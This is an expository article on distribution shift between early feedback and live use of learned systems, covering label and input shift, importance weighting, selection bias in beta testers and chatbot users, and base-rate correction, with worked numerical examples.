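# Distribution shift between early feedback and live deployment of learned systems

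## What can change between early feedback and live use

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build and approve a learned system and the data the system receives in use. A learned system is software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules, such as a spam filter, a news recommender or a chatbot. The examples usually come from a fairly small early group of experts, hired annotators, testers or first users. After release, the system serves the live population, meaning everyone who uses it, and they may make different requests or judge the same answers differently. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues point out that textbook methods assume identical distributions in training and in use, and they suspect that this assumption causes problems in almost any analysis of real-world data.

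### From editors' labels to full release

*Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a web page that picks articles for each visitor. Before launch, editors annotate a set of visitor profiles. In the formal version, each profile is labeled with a number between 0 and 1 for every article the page could show, where lower is better. These labels give full feedback, meaning they show how good every possible action would have been. The system uses them to learn a policy, a rule for choosing an action (here an article) for each input (here a profile).

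Once the page is live, the system measures visitors' reading time instead of the editors' opinion, and it can do so only for the stories it displays. Suppose the editors gave one kind of visitor a loss of 0.1 for an election report, 0.5 for a football story and 0.8 for a recipe, where lower is better. The policy shows the election report, the visitor leaves after a few seconds, and the system logs a loss of 0.7. Nobody can say whether the recipe would have done better, because the visitor never saw it. Feedback on only the chosen action is called bandit feedback, after the multi-armed bandit, which *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes as a simple framework for algorithms that make decisions over time under uncertainty. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) treats news the same way but uses clicks instead of reading time,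 so an article's expected reward is its click-through rate and articles that aren't shown yield no feedback.

A system has a warm start if it begins live learning with the editors' labels, and a cold start if it begins with no early data. Zhang and colleagues score both by regret, the system's total extra loss compared with the best policy in hindsight. A warm start spares early visitors from random experiments, but if the editors disagree enough with readers, the system can do worse than it would from a cold start.

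In practice, a small trial often comes between early feedback and public release, a step that the example of the article page leaves out. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such sequence for ChatGPT in detail. The company first trains the model on ideal responses written by humans or existing models. Internal experts then talk to the candidate model, and automated tests evaluate it on fixed datasets. Next, in an A/B test, a small number of users get the new version, and the company compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. Finally, the company releases the model to everyone. At that time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, "across every culture and context". For the article page, the same sequence would start with a few editors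 who score every article, move to a small share of visitors who each react to one article, and end with all visitors reacting in that same limited way.

Nobody can label every possible reply to a chatbot request, so full feedback in the editors' sense does not exist for chatbots. Developers can instead train a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score outputs and then supplies the scores for training another model. A reward model can score any reply, including replies that no person has rated, and to that extent it imitates full feedback. But each score only estimates what the labellers would have thought. If live users think otherwise, the error enters the second model's training. ChatGPT's training combined several reward signals, covering correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things, and OpenAI says their relative weighting helps shape the final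 behaviour.

Either early labels or live feedback can be the standard for measuring a system's error. For the article page, live feedback is a reasonable standard because the aim is to please readers. Zhang and colleagues also describe a machine translation case in which professional translators supply the early examples and users later report how satisfied they are. A user who cannot read the source language may be happy with a fluent mistranslation, so the expert labels remain the standard and user satisfaction is an imperfect proxy. Any claim that a system's error rose after launch therefore depends on a prior choice of whose labels to measure it against.

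### Input shift, label shift, reward shift and drift

Write X for the input and Y for the label, which may be the correct answer, a later outcome or a person's verdict on the output. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of every pair. There are two equivalent ways to factorise it:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X, Y) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

The first line combines how common each input is with how likely each label is given that input. The second combines how common each label is with how likely each input is given that label. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) ties the choice between them to whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs. The first line fits fraud detection, where a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and the second fits diagnosis, where a disease produces its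 symptoms.

Input shift, also called covariate shift, means that P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. Amos Storkey's opening chapter in the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues gives the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily, but not the risk for a person with given habits.

Label shift means that P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. This happens to a spam filter when the share of spam rises but spam and ordinary mail each look the same as before. Suppose a certain phrase occurs in 40% of spam and 5% of ordinary mail. When spam makes up 20% of all mail, a message with the phrase is spam with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.04), or 67%. When spam makes up 60%, the probability is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.02), or 92%. So P(Y | X) changes even though the meaning of "spam" does not. *Binary Quantification and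 Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) spells out this consequence because it is easy to miss.

Reward shift, or concept shift, means that the same input and output receive a different label, cost or rating. If the policy is fixed, the input determines the output, so reward shift appears as a change in P(Y | X). The article page is an example of reward shift alone, because Zhang and colleagues assume that editors and live readers deal with the same mix of profiles and differ only in the costs they attach to each article.

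Reward shift can appear in the data even when nobody changes their mind. For example, beginners might approve of long explanations 90% of the time and specialists 40%, while the system does not record who is who. If beginners make up 20% of the early group and 80% of live users, approval rises from 50% to 80%. The same request then appears to earn a different rating, although a developer who recorded expertise as part of the input would call this input shift. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) lists such unrecorded factors among the causes of a change in P(Y | X), together with measurement error and changes in user behaviour.

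Drift is any of these shifts unfolding over time after launch. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, looked for drift in WildChat, a collection of a million user queries to OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. They sorted the English opening prompts into twelve time periods and compared the periods using MAUVE, a measure of overlap between two bodies of text where values near 0 mean a large difference. The average score between earlier and later prompts was 0.54. In 2025, OpenAI described one such change, saying it was seeing more people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than it had even a year before.

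The definitions of label shift and input shift overlap. González and colleagues construct a case in which all positive examples fall in one range of values and all negative examples in a separate range. If positives become more common while the distribution of values within each class stays the same, this is label shift. It is also input shift, because the overall mix of values changes while each value still determines its class with certainty. To separate the two, they stipulate that "covariate shift" applies only when P(X | Y) also changes.

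When classes overlap, the two definitions differ, but the developer may be unable to tell which one applies. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that data alone cannot separate label shift from input shift when the live cases have no labels. In the spam filter example, the phrase appears in 12% of all mail early on and 26% after launch. If this is label shift, spam has risen to 60% of mail. If it is input shift, the probability that a message is spam is still 67% with the phrase and about 14% without it, and spam has risen only to 27% of mail. The unlabelled mail would look the same in either case. To tell which shift occurred, the developer needs either live labels or some knowledge of what caused the change.

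### Splitting the rise in error

Let p₀(x) be the share of input x in the early group and p₁(x) its share in the live population. Let Z₀(x) and Z₁(x) be the average loss on x under early and live labels. Loss can be any measure of badness, and here it is the error rate. Summed over all inputs, the overall loss is L₀ = Σ p₀(x) Z₀(x) in the early group and L₁ = Σ p₁(x) Z₁(x) in the live population.

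To separate the causes, add and subtract a mixed quantity, Σ p₁(x) Z₀(x), which is the loss that would result if live requests arrived but early labels still applied. Rearranging gives the decomposition that Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, use as their starting point:

L₁ − L₀ = Σ [p₁(x) − p₀(x)] Z₀(x) + Σ p₁(x) [Z₁(x) − Z₀(x)]

The first term is the change in input mix times the early loss. The second is the change in loss on each input, weighted by the live mix. The formula is exact, however large either change is.

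Suppose an assistant receives only coding requests and requests for personal advice. In the early group, 80% of requests are for coding and 20% are for advice. In live use, 40% are for coding and 60% are for advice. The error rate on coding is 5% in both settings. The error rate on advice is 20% according to early labels and 30% according to live labels.

| Request | Early share | Live share | Early error | Live error | First term | Second term |
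|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80% | 40% | 5% | 5% | −2 points | 0 points |
| Advice | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | +8 points | +6 points |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 8% | 20% | +6 points | +6 points |

If early requests are 80% coding and 20% advice, and the system's error rate is 5% on coding and 20% on advice, the early error is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8%. If live requests are 40% coding and 60% advice, the error under the early labels rises to 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 20 = 14%. If the live labels also raise the error rate on advice to 30%, the total becomes 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 30 = 20%. A developer can also get the 14% by giving each early example an importance weight, which is the live frequency of its input divided by the early frequency. Coding gets a weight of 0.5 and advice a weight of 3, so each early advice example counts six times as much as each coding example.

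The even split depends partly on the order of the steps. If the labels change first, while advice is still 20% of requests, the new labels account for only 2 points and the change in mix accounts for 10. The 4 points that move between the two causes come from the added error on the added advice requests, so they belong to neither cause alone. Cai and colleagues reduce the dependence on order by comparing early and live labels on a shared mix that favours inputs common in both groups. Their preferred formula gives a mix of 64% coding and 36% advice here. Moving from the early mix to the shared one then accounts for 2.4 points, changing the labels for 3.6, and moving on to the live mix for 6. The total is 12 points under every method, but they concede that the boundary between the two changes in mix can be somewhat arbitrary.

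A large second term also doesn't prove that users' standards have changed. Suppose the spam filter from earlier flags every message that contains the phrase. As spam grows from 20% to 60% of mail, the filter's error rises from 16% to 38%, and about 19 of those 22 percentage points fall in the second term. Label shift causes the entire increase. The formula has no separate term for label shift, which changes both P(X) and P(Y | X), so its effect is split between the two terms.

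Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases like the assistant's, where the input mix and the relationship between inputs and outputs change together. Their definition of concept shift requires the input mix to stay fixed, and they described simultaneous change as rarer than the other shifts and so hard that they considered it impossible to solve. Cai and colleagues start from the premise that real shifts combine both changes, which is more believable for a product that gains new users and new uses together.

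### What a held-out test set measures

Developers usually check a system on a held-out test set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training. If those examples come from the early group, their average error estimates Σ p₀(x) Z₀(x), which is 8% for the assistant. With 10,000 examples, the estimate would typically fall within about half a percentage point of 8%, and with a million it would be closer. But even a very large early test set can't reveal the live error of 20%, because both terms of the gap depend on p₁ or Z₁, which early examples don't measure.

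A breakdown by type of request would help a developer estimate the first term but not the second. It would show 5% on coding and 20% on advice. The developer could then learn the live mix from unlabelled live requests and use it to compute the 14%, and hence the first term. The second term requires live judgements of advice. If the early group had never asked for advice, there would be no Z₀ for advice to estimate, which is why Cai and colleagues insist that early and live labels can be compared only on inputs that both groups supply.

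Even a matching total is weak reassurance, because the two terms can have opposite signs and cancel. Harm can also be concentrated in one part of the population. Singh and colleagues imagine a model for predicting hospital readmissions that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another. That gap may look harmless even if some group of patients fares far worse.

A trial on randomly chosen live users samples p₁ and Z₁, at least as they stand during the trial and for whatever it records. OpenAI later judged that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals for the behaviour that went wrong. Storkey, in the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, calls it negligent in most settings to roll out a model without checking it in its actual environment, and adds that even a few labels from that environment can reveal a lot about shift. His main exception is a single prediction about the future,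 such as a pollster's election forecast, because the labels are available only when it is too late to use them.

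## Early users who differ from later users

People who try a product before its release are rarely a random sample of those who use it afterwards. Some volunteer because they enjoy new software, and others take part because a company hired or invited them. Selection is the process that determines who enters the early group. Selection bias is the error that results when a developer treats that group as a random sample of later users.

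The variable S equals 1 when a case enters the early data, so P(S = 1 | x) is the probability that a case with input x enters. The harm from this selection depends on whether the developer records the features that drive it and whether the probability is zero for any input.

### What selection does to a trained model

Sometimes entry into the early group depends only on features that the developer records as part of the input. For the assistant in the previous section, coding made up 80% of requests in the early group and 40% in live use. If the early coding and advice requests are each typical of all requests of their type, then P(Y | X) is the same in both groups, and selection has produced only an input shift.

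An input shift harms a model that must treat different kinds of input the same way. Suppose a developer must set a single default length for the assistant's answers. Brief answers draw complaints on 5% of coding requests and 30% of advice requests, while detailed answers draw complaints on 15% and 10%. In the early group, where 20% of requests are for advice, brief answers look better, with complaints on 10% of requests against 14% for detailed ones. In live use, where 60% of requests are for advice, brief answers draw complaints on 20% of requests and detailed ones on 12%. A model that can set the length separately for each kind of request avoids the problem. It can learn from either mix to be brief about code and detailed about advice, although it learns to be detailed about advice less reliably when few early users ask for it.

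Selection on unrecorded features does more damage because it can be mistaken for reward shift, as the unrecorded mix of beginners and specialists was in the previous section. Suppose some advice requests come from novices, who get a bad answer 32% of the time, and the rest from practised users, who phrase their questions well and get a bad answer 12% of the time. Novices send 40% of advice requests in the early group and 90% in live use. The error on advice then rises from 20% to 30%, as it did for the assistant. A model trained on the early data learns what suits a group of mostly practised users, and more data from the same source only increases its confidence. This happens only if the hidden feature affects both who enters the early group and the label. A higher share of left-handed testers, for example, would probably not make the advice worse.

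Some kinds of user may also be missing from the early group, so that P(S = 1 | x) = 0. The model still produces outputs for them by extrapolating from other people's data. Stavova, Ukrop and colleagues (2018), in *A large-scale comparative study of beta testers and standard users*, describe a software company in the 1990s that tested its product at only one site. The developers changed the product based on the results, and it came to fit that site so closely that the company couldn't market it to other institutions.

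### Reweighting the early cases

A developer who knows the live mix can correct for selection on recorded features without collecting any new labels. The method is importance weighting, which produced the assistant's 14% in the previous section. It starts from the same mixed quantity, Σ p₁(x) Z₀(x), the loss on live requests if early labels still applied. Multiplying and dividing each term by p₀(x), the early share of input x, gives

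Σ p₁(x) Z₀(x) = Σ p₀(x) · [p₁(x) / p₀(x)] · Z₀(x) = Σ p₀(x) w(x) Z₀(x)

where w(x) = p₁(x) / p₀(x) is the importance weight. The last expression is an average over the early group. The developer can therefore estimate it from early cases alone, by multiplying the loss on each case by its weight and taking the mean. If P(Y | X) is the same in both groups, the result is an unbiased estimate of live loss for any fixed model, as *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (2021) sets out.

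In an influential 2000 paper, the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira used the same weights for training. According to *Stratified Learning* (2021), he showed that a model fitted by weighted maximum likelihood approaches the one with the lowest live loss as the early data grow. In the answer-length example, weighting turns the early comparison of 10% against 14% into the live comparison of 20% against 12%, so training picks detailed answers.

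Bianca Zadrozny connected the weights to selection in 2004. If the early group comes out of the live population, Bayes' rule gives p₀(x) = p₁(x) P(S = 1 | x) / P(S = 1), and so

w(x) = P(S = 1) / P(S = 1 | x)

Each case's weight is inversely proportional to its chance of entering the early group. The assistant's advice cases count six times as much as its coding cases because someone with a coding request was six times as likely to be in the early group as someone with an advice request.

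Take 1,000 of the assistant's early cases: 800 coding cases with a weight of 0.5 and 200 advice cases with a weight of 3. Weighting makes some of them count for little, and the usual measure of the loss in precision is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = (400 + 600)² / (200 + 1,800) = 500

The 1,000 early cases are worth about 400 cases drawn at random from live use. The formula gives about 500 because it treats every loss as equally noisy, but here the losses on advice vary more than those on coding.

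The corrected error estimate is 14%, with a 95% margin of about 3.4 percentage points either way. The true live error is 20%, well outside that margin. Weighting changes only how much each early label counts, so it can't correct for the rise in advice errors from 20% to 30%.

If the remaining gap comes from the novices described above, the developer can correct for it by recording users' experience, which turns the hidden selection into an ordinary input shift. Coding cases and advice cases from practised users each get a weight of 0.5, advice cases from novices each get 6.75, and the corrected estimate becomes 20%. This estimate is less precise because the weighting reduces the effective sample size from 500 to about 258. If live users instead apply different standards to the same answers, the developer can't detect this from any feature of the early cases and needs live judgements.

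Weighting also requires knowing the mix of users in live deployment, which nobody has observed before release. A developer can guess the mix or take it from a similar product, but any error in the estimate will make the weights wrong.

### Why weighting fails without overlap

Every weight has p₀(x) in its denominator, so the derivation works only if the early group contains every kind of input that occurs in live use. This condition is called overlap or shared support. If 10% of live requests are spoken and every early request was typed, there are no spoken cases to weight up, so the weighted average describes only the other 90% of live use. *Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting* (2021) observes that if early and live inputs have nothing in common and no known link, one generally can't learn anything about the live group from the early one.

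A tiny overlap is not much better. If one early request in 1,000 was spoken, that request gets a weight of 100 and the others about 0.9 each. The 1,000 requests then give about as much precision as 93 equally weighted ones. The spoken request makes up a tenth of the estimate, so the estimated error is 10 points higher if it went badly than if it went well. *Stratified Learning* reviews theoretical results showing that large weights make predictions unreliable and can greatly increase variance.

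One compromise is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the original bias. With square roots, the assistant's 1,000 cases have an effective sample size of 832 instead of 500, but the estimated error drops from 14% to 10.7%, closer to the uncorrected 8%.

### Why weights often change little in large neural networks

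Weights mattered in the answer-length example because the model couldn't fit every training example, but a large enough neural network can. Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested what weights do in such networks in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*

Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the class weights changed how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number no longer had any clear relation to the weights. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same label. Agreement was 78% among networks that had the same class weights and differed only in their random starting point. The 82% is somewhat inflated because each of the 17 models was a majority vote over nine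 runs. Still, changing the class weights by a factor of thousands apparently mattered no more than changing the random starting point. The effect of the weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases.

The usual training loss may explain this. Once a network classifies an example correctly, its loss on that example shrinks roughly as e^(−m), where m is the margin by which it scores the right label above the wrong one. Multiplying that loss by 256 has the same effect as reducing m by ln 256, or about 5.5. But a network that already fits all its examples can keep lowering its loss by increasing every margin, and this fixed offset matters less as the margins grow. For linear models on separable data, earlier theory shows that training converges in direction to a boundary that depends only on where the examples lie, not on their weights.

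Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect. They considered this an awkward remedy because that effect then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect.

Later work has mostly explained the result rather than overturned it. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained formally why the effect of the weights fades when a model can separate its training data. But real training stops after a finite number of steps, and *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that weights can then still affect how well the model generalises, through the margins and the balance between early and live data. Developers often train large language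 models on most of the text only once or a few times, which is closer to the early phase of Byrd and Lipton's experiments, when the weights still had an effect, than to the end. Byrd and Lipton also weighted examples by class, as one would for label shift, so their experiments are only indirect evidence about weighting by input.

The result concerns training, not measurement. The assistant's 14% came from weighting a finished model's errors on held-out cases, which works equally well for a network of any size.

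### Early users of ChatGPT and Claude

The largest body of evidence on early users comes from chatbots. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) studied users of the consumer version of ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. They had no record of gender, so they classified users by first name. In the first few months, about 80% of weekly active users had typically masculine names. By June 2025, 48% did. The change was gradual. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, reports that 37% of classifiable users had typically feminine names in January 2024.

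Correcting for gender alone would have been easy if the developer had known the 2025 mix of users two years in advance. Reweighting the users of early 2023 to match those of mid-2025 requires weights of 0.6 and 2.6, which gives 1,000 early cases an effective sample size of about 610. People with typically feminine names were relatively more likely to ask for help with writing and practical guidance, while those with typically masculine names more often wanted technical help, information or images.

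People's requests changed faster than the makeup of the user base. Using automated classifiers on a random sample of messages, Chatterji and colleagues found that the share unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages grew 3.4-fold over that year, while non-work messages grew eightfold.

The growth in non-work use could mean that newcomers were more interested in personal uses, or that existing users had changed their habits. To separate the two, Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by when they signed up. Later cohorts sent a larger share of non-work messages, but the differences were fairly small, and non-work messages were the majority in every cohort. More than two thirds of the growth happened within cohorts, so most of it came from existing users.

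This limits what developers can achieve through better recruitment. A perfectly representative panel of users in June 2024 would have matched the users of June 2025 more closely, but it would still have recorded their habits from a year earlier. Following the same panel over time would have caught much of the change. The cohort figures can't separate changes in people's tastes from changes in the product, which gained features during the year.

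Some users may also have moved their work to other tools. Technical help fell from 18% of work-related messages in July 2024 to just over 10% a year later. The study covers only consumer accounts, so programmers who switched to another tool would drop out of the count even if they were still interested in code. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) excludes Codex, the company's coding agent, and notes that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from the chatbot.

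ChatGPT's user base has continued to broaden. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people who mainly use a language other than English now make up over half of active users. It also reports that six months after joining, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first 28 days. The increase in messages is better evidence of changing habits, because the count of tasks is cumulative and can't fall.

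Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published comparable data in March 2026, with more detail on how experienced users were. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared conversations from one week in February 2026 with a sample from November 2025. On the Claude.ai website, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes part of this to a rise in signups that brought in more casual users. Other causes had little to do with newcomers. Coding was moving from the website to Claude Code, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday.

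Longer-standing users made different requests from newer ones. People who had signed up a year earlier devoted 38% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users. The requests whose users had been signed up longest, on average, included AI research and revising manuscripts, while those whose users were newest included writing haikus, checking sports scores and choosing food for a party.

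Anthropic also found that conversations by people who had joined at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed than everyone else's. A gap of about 3 points remained when Anthropic compared people within the same narrow task, such as financial analysis of a specific company, which suggests that easier tasks don't fully explain the difference. After further adjustment for the model, the type of use and the country, the gap was about 4 points.

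If a developer tested Claude only on its experienced users, weighting the results by task would not remove all of the error. The developer would also have to weight by experience, or by whatever experience is a proxy for. Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so if it tends to favour well-phrased requests, some of the gap in success may come from how it judged them.

Anthropic suggests that people may learn to use Claude better with practice, but it recognises two other explanations. Early adopters may have been more skilled from the start, and people for whom Claude worked badly may have left. Departures alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose half of new users succeed 80% of the time and the other half 60%, for an average of 70%. If half of the less successful group quits within six months, the average among the remaining users rises to 73.3% without anyone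 improving. Anthropic's controls for task and country don't rule this out, because two people with the same task in the same country can still differ in skill. A better test would follow the same people from their first day and count those who leave.

If early users do better than newcomers because they have had more practice, newcomers will improve and the early results will become more representative of live performance with time. If early users do better because those who struggled have already left, the average among newcomers who stay will also rise, but the product will not have worked for the ones who leave.

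Surveying users adds another layer of selection, because even when the invitations are random, the people who answer may not be a random sample. For its June report, Anthropic (2026) invited a random sample of Claude users to take a survey, then linked about 9,700 respondents to their usage and excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions. Only 12% of respondents were women. About 30% worked in computer and mathematical jobs, which is close to that field's share of Claude use but far above its 4% share of US employment. The respondents were therefore a poor guide to the wider workforce that a broader release would reach.

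### Beta testers and ordinary users

Chatbot usage logs can be used to compare early adopters with later ones, but both groups are using a released product. Stavova and colleagues compared people who tried software before its release with those who used it afterwards. They worked with ESET, a security software company that let anyone download a test version. After removing duplicates, they had data on 77,028 beta testers' devices from 2015 and 499,142 standard users' devices from early 2016.

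Beta testers differed only slightly from standard users and only partly fit the popular image of gadget enthusiasts. They were more likely to run the newest versions of Windows, but their hardware was almost the same, and slightly more of them had slow processors. They were 33 on average, compared with nearly 36 for standard users. They were also somewhat more likely to be men and rated their computer skills higher, at 4.46 on a six-point scale compared with 4.18.

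Geography was the exception. Iran accounted for 16.2% of standard users but only 3.0% of testers, and the United States for 10.1% of standard users but only 2.0% of testers. Mexico had the largest share of testers, at 7.4%, but was not among the 15 most common countries of standard users. These differences could matter a good deal for software that has to work in different languages and under local conditions.

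Even so, Stavova and colleagues concluded that the testers represented standard users reasonably well, because the two groups overlapped in devices and demographics. They sorted devices into 116 combinations of hardware and operating system, and the combinations with no testers covered only 52 standard users, or 0.01%. When they sorted people by age, gender and education, only two of 42 groups had no testers, and both were groups of women in their seventies.

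The size of the trial made this possible. Matching the testers to the standard users would require a weight of about 5 for the United States, but the trial included 1,560 American devices. A trial with the same proportions and only 100 testers would have had two Americans. This is why companies with fewer testers should choose them more carefully, as Stavova and colleagues advise.

The evidence on personal traits is weaker than the evidence on devices. Only about 5% of standard users and 7% of testers filled in the questionnaire, and the study covered only the English version of the software. It therefore provides little evidence about customers who preferred another language, whom testers in an English trial would have represented least well.

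### When an unusual early group does no harm

These studies measure differences between people, not whether a system built on the early group's feedback served later users worse. Such differences don't necessarily have that effect. The assistant's error on coding was 5% in both groups, even though coding was twice as common in one as in the other, and whether a program compiles doesn't depend on who asked for it.

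Early users who differ from later users can still yield a good model if the differences don't affect the right answer, or if the developer records the differences that do. In the second case, the early group must also include enough people of every kind, and the model must be flexible enough to treat them differently. Whether there are enough depends more on their number than on their share of the group. For example, a kind of request that makes up 2% of a trial with 100,000 requests still supplies 2,000 examples.

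An unusual group can be more useful than a representative one. Suppose 1% of live requests concern medical emergencies, where mistakes can cause serious harm. A random sample of 1,000 requests would contain about ten of these. A developer who deliberately collects 500 can learn far more about them, and can use importance weights to restore the true proportions when calculating the overall error. Similarly, skilled testers may be well suited to finding bugs but not to judging whether a beginner can install the product. Stavova and colleagues argue that different purposes of testing call for different testers.

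The argument fails when the system works partly because the early users are skilled. Anthropic found a gap within the same task, which suggests this may happen with chatbots, whatever the gap's cause. A practised user who states exactly what they want may never see the bad answer that a vague request would produce. If nobody in the early group writes vague requests, the developer has no examples of that failure to give more weight.

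## Outcomes that are rarer or commoner after launch

Developers can select early cases by outcome as well as by who sent them. Experts building a labelled set for a detector tend to look for positive cases, which are examples of what the detector should find, such as cancer or hate speech. The base rate, or share of positive cases, can then be many times higher in the early data than in live use. If positive cases look the same in both settings, and negative cases do too, the difference is called label shift, and a developer can correct for it without live labels.

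### Why early sets hold so many positives

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare outcomes. *HateDay*, a dataset by Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), consists of 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day, and on average only 0.7% of them were hateful. At that rate, an annotator would have to read about 143,000 tweets to find 1,000 hateful ones. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) explains that dataset builders therefore give up representative coverage to save money.

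Medical researchers face the same problem, since cancer can be far more common in a study than in routine screening. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used one cancer for every healthy case to study how radiologists read mammograms in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports 6.2 cancers per 1,000 women in a German screening programme with 461,818 participants.

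Other early sets have a high share of positives because of where the cases come from. A hospital clinic sees patients whom a doctor already suspects of being ill, and their disease is often advanced. Developers may also pick cases because they are difficult. OpenAI built safety benchmarks for its GPT-5.6 model around conversations that its existing models did not yet handle ideally. Such conversations can be extremely rare in live use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

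### What happens to the alarms

Take a detector with a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of positive cases, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it leaves 90% of negative cases unflagged. Half of the early cases are positive, but only 2% of live cases are. For 10,000 cases of each kind, the results are:

| | Early (50% positive) | Live (2% positive) |
|---|---|---|
| Positives flagged | 4,500 | 180 |
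| Negatives flagged | 500 | 980 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90% | 15.5% |
| Positives missed | 500 | 20 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The detector still tells positives from negatives as well as it did before. Most of its alarms are wrong because there are now 49 negatives for every positive, and a tenth of those negatives set off an alarm. Accuracy stays at 90%, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would not notice the false alarms. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a detector that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate on live cases.

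A precision of 15.5% is far too low if an alarm automatically deletes a post or sends a patient to surgery. If a person checks each alarm, the detector still saves a lot of work, because reviewing 11.6% of the cases finds 90% of the positives. Tonneau and colleagues similarly found that, with the best public hate speech models, people had to review at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. At OpenAI's estimated base rate for psychosis or mania, however, only about one in 1,100 alarms from the detector in the table would be correct.

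### Correcting a predicted probability

Many detectors also give each case a score, which is the estimated probability that it is positive. A score learned from early data has the early base rate built into it. Let π₀ be the early base rate, π₁ the live one, s the early score for input x, and s′ the correct live score. By Bayes' rule,

P₀(x | positive) = s · p₀(x) / π₀

P₁(x | positive) = s′ · p₁(x) / π₁

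Under label shift the left sides are equal, which gives s′ = s · (π₁/π₀) · p₀(x)/p₁(x). The same steps for negative cases give 1 − s′ = (1 − s) · [(1 − π₁)/(1 − π₀)] · p₀(x)/p₁(x). The factor p₀(x)/p₁(x) is unknown, but it is the same in both expressions and the two must add up to 1, so it cancels:

s′ = s(π₁/π₀) / [s(π₁/π₀) + (1 − s)(1 − π₁)/(1 − π₀)]

For the detector, π₁/π₀ is 0.02/0.50 = 0.04, and the ratio for negatives is 0.98/0.50 = 1.96. A score of 0.90 becomes 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.196) = 0.155, which matches the share of correct alarms in the table.

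The correction divides the odds implied by every score by 49, so the cases stay in the same order. But to flag only cases that are more likely positive than not, a developer would have to raise the threshold on the early score from 0.50 to 0.98.

Outcomes can also become more common after launch. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia detector trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease and still used during a winter outbreak. If 5% of patients have pneumonia during the outbreak, the detector's score of 0.30 should be corrected to 0.96. Without the correction, a doctor might send home a patient who is almost certainly ill.

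### Estimating the live base rate without labels

The correction requires π₁, which nobody knows until someone labels live cases. But the developer can count alarms. Positives trigger alarms at a rate of 0.90 and negatives at a rate of 0.10, so the overall alarm rate a is

a = 0.90 π₁ + 0.10 (1 − π₁)

and therefore

π₁ = (a − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10)

An alarm rate of 11.6% implies a true rate of (0.116 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 2%. Epidemiologists have long used this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

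When positives are rare, the estimate is unreliable because nearly all alarms are false. With 10,000 live cases, random variation in the alarm rate alone gives a 95% margin of about 0.8 percentage points around the 2%. If the developer measured the detector's false alarm rate on only 500 early negatives, uncertainty in that rate adds a margin of about 3 points, however many live cases there are. The estimate can be negative if the alarm rate is below 10%.

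Lipton and colleagues extend the method to any number of outcomes. A prediction ŷ depends on the true label y only through the input. If each outcome looks the same before and after launch, it therefore draws the same mix of predictions, and

P₁(ŷ = i) = Σⱼ P₀(ŷ = i | y = j) · P₁(y = j)

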